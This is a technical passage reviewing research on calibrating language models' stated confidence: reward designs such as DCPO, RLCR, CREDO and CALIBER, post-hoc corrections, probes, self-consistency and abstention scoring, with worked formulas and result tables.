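DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute difference between the reported confidence and its target. Suppose six of eight answers are right and the model can't tell which. The targets are then 87.5% for the six right answers and 37.5% for the two wrong ones. Reporting 87.5% for all eight gives an average difference of 12.5 points, while reporting the honest 75% gives 18.75, so the reward favors overconfidence. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training yields honest confidence on average, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

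DCPO was originally tested only on the kind of task it had been trained on, mathematics or code. When Wang and colleagues retested it after mathematics training, its ECE outside mathematics was 0.32, about the same as RLCR's 0.31. Separating the rewards may protect accuracy, but it did not make calibration transfer better to other domains.

### When a model only writes a few numbers

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the numbers that models write before reinforcement learning begins. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model tries. If the model writes number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that number earns $u_i$ on average compared with $J$ across all numbers, its score changes at the rate

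$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A model that reports 30% confidence only once in a thousand responses will hardly learn to use that value, even where it would be ideal. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1 points less accurate on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. That is a sensitivity of about 0.25 points of confidence per point of accuracy, less than the 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in untrained people.

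Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between its own mark and the question's success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the training covers the whole range. The model learns to report confidence from all the selected examples, but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers.

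Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT lowered off-domain ECE for all five methods tested, including from 0.31 to 0.18 for RLCR and from 0.32 to 0.17 for DCPO. With DCPO, the Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always stating the average accuracy. Fine-tuning alone lowered ECE to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so confidence matched accuracy better overall but distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well.

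Fan and colleagues also found that models reuse a few numbers when stating their confidence. Their method, CREDO, avoids written numbers by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. Because this value varies continuously, training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to generate a better number. In one set of mathematics runs, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 0.167 and 68.2% for RLCR. A separate confidence predictor attached to a GRPO model had an ECE of 0.106, close to CREDO's.

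CREDO also uses a target that mixes an answer's mark with its group's accuracy, and Fan and colleagues work out the resulting bias. With eight answers per question and equal weights, the best readout is

$$c^* = 0.5625\,\mu + 0.4375\,p,$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that this particular answer is right and $p$ is the model's average accuracy on the question. If the model usually has a 50% chance but has found an argument that makes this answer 90% likely, the best readout is only about 73%.

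The out-of-domain tests of CREDO train a model on mathematics and test it on code, or the reverse. The code-trained version had an ECE of 0.12 on mathematics, compared with 0.17 for RLCR and 0.34 for GRPO. Both subjects have exact checkers, so these results provide little evidence about calibration in medicine.

### Confidence in the reasoning and before it

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model report its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty, which grows with $(c_a - c_r)^2$ when the answer is right and with $c_r^2$ when it is wrong. The penalty is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

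The extra penalty also changes which number earns the most. If both parts of it have weight $w$, the best report for an answer with chance $p$ of being right is

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + w\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $w = 1$, the model should report 40% when the true chance is 50%, and 69% when it is 80%. RL-ARC therefore rewards underconfidence, which can look like better calibration wherever models are still overconfident.

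Outside the training domain, Lee and Lee's method had a lower expected calibration error than RLCR on all three models: 0.16 versus 0.20, 0.17 versus 0.22, and 0.19 versus 0.28. Its Brier scores were 0.26, 0.23 and 0.25. A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would have scored about 0.25 in each case, so only Qwen3-8B, at 0.23, clearly did better than this baseline.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (*CALIBER*, 2026) train a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only judge how likely it is to solve the question, so the target is the share of correct answers among those sampled for that question. Afterwards it can judge the answer it gave, so the target is whether that answer was marked correct. Both confidence numbers receive a Brier-style reward. On held-out mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter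 model trained this way had an expected calibration error 52.5% lower than that of the best method using a single confidence number.

CALIBER also had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, two of its three off-domain sets. Matching each number to its own target helped most on such unfamiliar questions. However, all the off-domain tests of these methods use questions with settled answers. None of them involves forecasting, diagnosing a patient or estimating the effect of a policy.

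### Training on events that have happened

Training on resolved forecasts comes closer to those questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions from a prediction market. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 on later market questions and was better calibrated. Turtel and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and Damani and colleagues followed their example in RLCR. Bereket and Leskovec later identified that division as a cause of overconfidence when outcomes are random.

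A proper scoring rule is not enough to ensure success. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) argue that such rewards can still degrade calibration in practice, and their remedy is to reduce noise. A simple calculation shows why noise matters so much in forecasting. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model says 80%. The Brier reward changes with the forecast at the rate $2(y-q)$, which is +0.4 if the event happens and −1.6 if it doesn't. The average is

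$$0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 1.6 = -0.2,$$

so training does push the forecast down on average. But in 70% of cases the push is in the wrong direction. The number of independent events needed for the average push to be twice its standard error is

$$\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2} = \frac{4 \times 0.21}{0.01} = 84.$$

For an error of 5 points instead of 10, it takes about four times as many.

In mathematics, a developer can learn how hard a problem is by having the model try it 32 times. Forecasting an election 32 times doesn't show how uncertain the election was, because every forecast is scored against the same outcome. The developer would need outcomes from more elections. The group targets in DCPO and CREDO have the same limitation. If every forecast in a group picks the eventual winner, the group's accuracy is 100%, however uncertain the election was.

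### From forecasts to medicine and policy

Turtel and colleagues showed that calibration learned on some market questions extends to later ones. We can't tell from good results on more market questions whether it also extends to medicine or policy.

There are reasons to expect some transfer. A model trained on forecasts has to give intermediate probabilities, because even perfect reasoning can't settle most of the questions. Participants in Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiments were about as well calibrated on predictions as on facts. RLCR's off-domain results show that lower confidence can carry over to subjects the reward never scored.

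Lower confidence could also be wrong for the new subject. Prediction-market questions usually have clear criteria and a deadline within months, and most of the proposed events may not happen. A model trained on them could learn to doubt that anything will change soon. That doubt is sensible for a resignation or a new law, but it is little help in judging whether a rash is an allergy. Policy questions are harder still, because forecasting that homelessness will fall in a city is different from estimating how much of the fall a rent cap would cause.

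Researchers could test whether calibration transfers by training one copy of a model on forecasts and another on mathematics, with the same Brier reward. They could then compare the two copies, at equal accuracy, on patients with confirmed diagnoses and on unpublished results of policy trials. Comparing each copy with a constant forecast would show whether it had learned to judge individual cases or only to set a better average level of confidence.

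### Honesty only where the reward keeps score

A scoring rule guarantees honest confidence only on the distribution of questions that it scores. For training questions $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, RLCR maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[p_x^2 - (q_x - p_x)^2\bigr].$$

This expression doesn't include confidence on questions outside $D$. Two models could earn the same reward on algebra but report 60% and 99% confidence in the same diagnosis. Training could produce either model, depending on how the network generalises, and the theory behind the reward doesn't determine that.

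Even within $D$, a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best by always reporting its average accuracy. If it reports the same confidence on harder questions outside $D$, it will be overconfident.

Developers can widen $D$ by also training on confirmed diagnoses, trial results and resolved forecasts. Each addition extends the guarantee to more questions of the same kind, such as those about diseases that a test can identify or policies that have been through a trial. It can't extend the guarantee to questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what would have happened in a particular city if it hadn't adopted a rent cap.

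## Corrections that need no retraining

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can adjust the confidence it reports, estimate its confidence another way, or change what they ask. Many of these corrections still need answers marked right or wrong, which exist mainly in domains where feedback was already reliable, such as mathematics. A correction that works there is of little use to a doctor unless it also works in medicine.

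### Rescaling the reported number

Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides the log-odds of every reported probability $p$ by a constant $T$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The correction for hedged forecasts used the same formula with a $T$ of about 0.58. A $T$ above 1 instead moves every probability towards 50%. Suppose a model reports 95% on a set of mathematics problems and gets 80% right. Those are odds of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the correction needs $T = \ln 19/\ln 4 \approx 2.12$. The same $T$ turns a reported 99% into 90% and a reported 70% into 60%.

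If the model also reports 95% on medical questions but gets only 60% right, the correction still gives 80%, which is 20 points too high. These questions need a $T$ of about 7.3, but finding that value requires marked medical answers. On an easy medical exam where the model gets 92% right, the correction increases the error by replacing 95%, which was 3 points too high, with 80%, which is 12 points too low.

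Temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. It also can't move a probability across 50%, which matters when most answers are wrong. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied it to token probabilities from AI agents, which use software tools over several steps. ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. The corrected Brier score on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.278, close to the 0.25 that always reporting 50% would give, so the correction had probably moved most probabilities nearly as far as it could.

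Token probabilities after a chain of thought are a poor basis for rescaling. When nearly all of them are close to 1, the differences between them are mostly noise, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), and rescaling cannot recover information from noise.

A change of subject is easier to handle if only the share of right answers changes, while right and wrong answers each keep their usual spread of confidence. Statisticians call this label shift, and *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that corrections for it exist. If accuracy was $a$ on the old questions and is $a'$ on the new ones, the correction multiplies the odds of each calibrated probability by

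$$\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

If a model's average accuracy drops from 80% to 60% on a new subject, its confidence can be corrected by multiplying the odds that each answer is right by 0.375, so 95% confidence becomes 88% and 80% becomes 60%. This requires only an estimate of average accuracy on the new subject. But it fails if the new subject has more misleading questions, because the model is then more confident in its wrong answers than before.

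Two methods correct confidence using a base model instead of labeled answers, because a base model's token probabilities are often better calibrated than those of the finished model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits its correction to unlabeled questions from the new subject. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, even though the base model came from another developer. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the finished model's response to its base model and uses the average probability the base model gives to the text as the confidence score. This lowered ECE by an average of 43% compared with the best earlier methods that needed no labels. Both methods assume that the base model is well calibrated on the new subject, and checking that requires labeled answers.

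### Predicting errors with a second model

Damani and colleagues trained three separate predictors to estimate the chance that their plain RLVR model had answered correctly. Two were classifiers, full 7-billion-parameter models that took the question and the whole solution as input. The third was a probe, a linear formula applied to the RLVR model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. All three learned from solutions marked right or wrong in the trained domain. The table gives their AUROC and ECE.

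| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Other subjects, after mathematics | HotpotQA | Other subjects, after HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the RLVR model | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| Classifier (cross-entropy loss) | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| Classifier (Brier loss) | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.33 |
| Probe | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.38 |

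In mathematics, the classifiers were as well calibrated as the RLCR model and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On other subjects, the cross-entropy classifier's ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.33 and the probe's from 0.13 to 0.30. All the predictors still beat the RLVR model's stated confidence, but their off-domain Brier scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, worse than the 0.25 from always stating the average accuracy.

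Lower accuracy explains only part of this. A predictor whose average confidence stayed at 73%, the RLVR model's accuracy in mathematics, would overestimate accuracy by about 20 points on subjects where it was 52.5%. The fall in AUROC suggests that the predictors had also learned signs of error that are specific to mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a predictor can fail in level without failing in discrimination. Their predictor is a logistic formula based on how an agent's token probabilities change from step to step. They fitted it on one question set and used it on another:

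| Fitted on → used on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the second set | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

In the last row, the transferred predictor ranked answers as well as one fitted on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to different patterns of reasoning, though the exam's difficulty is a simpler explanation. Someone who knew roughly how rarely the agent succeeded could have corrected much of the error. On GPQA, the transferred predictor also lost some discrimination, which adjusting the overall level of its probabilities cannot restore.

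A single predictor fitted on seven question sets together worked better. On GAIA, a test of AI agents that was not among the seven, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always reporting 50%. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model trained to estimate confidence on mathematics problems stayed well calibrated on factual questions, so predictors don't always fail when the subject changes.

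### Probes on forecasting models

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with a form of RLVR to forecast events from news articles. The paper trained the probes on about 52,000 past questions with known outcomes, then tested the best-calibrated type of probe on new questions from the same collection and on two question sets from other news sources.

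| Test questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |

The probe kept its advantage on both outside sets. But its error on the Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on the original collection, and larger than the error of stated confidence on the same Al Jazeera questions.

In Sarfati and colleagues' results on the original collection, the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at picking out wrong forecasts (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). It mainly corrected the level of confidence, since forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. For this model, that supports a narrower claim than their conclusion, which is that the model is overconfident more because it misreports what it knows about its own reliability than because it lacks that knowledge.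 Temperature scaling might have made the same correction with far fewer marked answers, but they did not try it on forecasts. They did recalibrate stated confidence in a mathematics test of a model trained with DCPO. In that test, recalibrated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), although the probe was better than any alternative at separating right answers from wrong ones.

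The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, are stronger evidence that a model's activations contain information missing from its stated confidence. A probe fitted on about 12,000 marked forecasts raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783 and lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.102. But a probe needs access to activations, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

### Asking the same question several times

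Measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree requires no graded answers, and it works when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose that three of eight answers are right. If the five wrong answers all differ, the right answer is the most common, with only 38% agreement. If the five are identical, the wrong answer is the most common, with 63% agreement, and sampling more answers won't correct it.

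Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often errors coincide. If $n_a$ of a model's $n$ wrong answers to a problem are the answer $a$, two wrong answers chosen at random match with probability

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, without changing their weights. Thinking raised $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH-500. It also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement among answers is therefore misleading on fewer problems when a model thinks, but the remaining errors are harder to spot.

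In earlier work that Althoubi summarises, a detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46, worse than chance, for errors that the model repeated every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of DeepSeek's nine errors on trivia questions recurred in all three extra samples, as did two of Claude Sonnet's eight. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options rather than their content. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the options, because the model tended to avoid the last position.

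The level of agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Sarfati and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement among ten forecasts fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% for most of that range and ended at 33%. Judged by agreement, the same model can therefore look very overconfident at 0.2 and slightly underconfident at 2.0.

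Averaging the model's stated confidence has a different limitation. If each number has a constant bias $b$ and random noise with variance $v$, the mean squared error of an average of $K$ numbers is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{K}.$$

With a bias of 20 points and noise of 10 points, averaging ten repeats reduces the mean squared error only from 0.050 to 0.041. Damani and colleagues found that averaging several assessments of the same answer improved calibration only modestly, because the assessments hardly differed.

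Agreement can also replace marked answers as the data for fitting a correction. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on mathematics in eight languages. In languages not used to fit the correction, ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. This kind of correction will still treat a consistently repeated error as a right answer.

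### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

A prompt can also state the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, with a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it explained a rule equivalent to this one. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved by less.

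In a further step, the model answered twice and declined if the two answers conflicted. This raised GPT-5's score to 0.30. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the same step lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy from 49% to 42%, so this effective safeguard would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

Neither step needs marked answers. But stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model follows it, as the four models' negative scores at higher penalties showed. The test used only short factual questions, and a prompt that works on those might not work on diagnoses. Wording can also change the result. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, rephrasing the request for confidence moved 4 to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

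Because accuracy-based grading rewards guessing, several researchers want benchmarks to change. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score right, wrong and declined answers separately, report how often each model declines, identify questions on which declining is correct, and publish ECE and Brier scores alongside accuracy. These reforms wouldn't change a finished model, but they would help people choose between models. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, three of which appear here:

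| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answering | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth when each error lost a point. Never answering scored higher than all eight models at both penalties, which is why Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties. A model that answers only when it is sure will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so calibration figures need similar care. The scheme needs an answer key and short answers, so it doesn't work for an essay on rent control.

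### Keeping a record where no answer key exists

Someone who asks about a new subject can begin with a base rate, such as how often comparable policies achieved their aim. They can then use the model's number only to adjust it. If $b$ is the base rate, $q$ is the model's probability for this case and $\bar q$ is its average probability over similar cases, a simple estimate is

$$p = b + s\,(q - \bar q).$$

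If 30% of comparable policies worked ($b$), and the model gives such policies an average of 70% ($\bar q$) and this one 90%, then with $s = 0.5$ the estimate is 40%. Neither $b$ nor $\bar q$ requires grading the model's answers. Only $s$, which measures how well the model separates good cases from bad ones, has to come from experience, so it should start low.

Users gain that experience by recording, before each outcome, the question, the model's version, the exact prompt, the probability, the base rate and what would count as "yes". Once the outcomes are known, they compare the model's Brier score with the score for always giving the base rate. If the base rate does better, the model's raw probabilities shouldn't replace it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out that ECE is unreliable when a model uses only two or three confidence values, so counting how many of the answers given at 90%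 turned out right is simpler.

Suppose that a model's 90% answers are really right 75% of the time. In 40 resolved questions, a calibrated model would make about four errors and this one about ten. If the user treats eight or more errors as a sign of overconfidence, the chance of accusing a calibrated model is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{40-k} \approx 4\%.$$

Replacing 0.1 with 0.25 and 0.9 with 0.75 gives an 82% chance of catching the overconfident model. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of questions, with the threshold set to keep false alarms below 5%.

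| Resolved answers given at 90% | Errors that count as a warning | False alarms | Overconfident model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more | 1% | 22% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 59% |
| 40 | 8 or more | 4% | 82% |
| 80 | 14 or more | 3% | 96% |

About 40 resolved questions are enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but detecting a gap of 5 points, between 90% and 85%, takes roughly 250.

These figures assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of $m$ whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only about

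$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Forty questions about eight cities, five for each city, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 13. It is better to ask one question about each of 40 cities than 40 questions about one.

For a question that will never be settled, like the effect of a rent cap on homelessness, the user can ask the model about related outcomes that will be known within a year, such as whether rents, evictions or building permits in a city will rise. If the model's 90% forecasts about those outcomes come true only 75% of the time, the user has good reason to discount its 90% confidence in a claim about the cap's effect.
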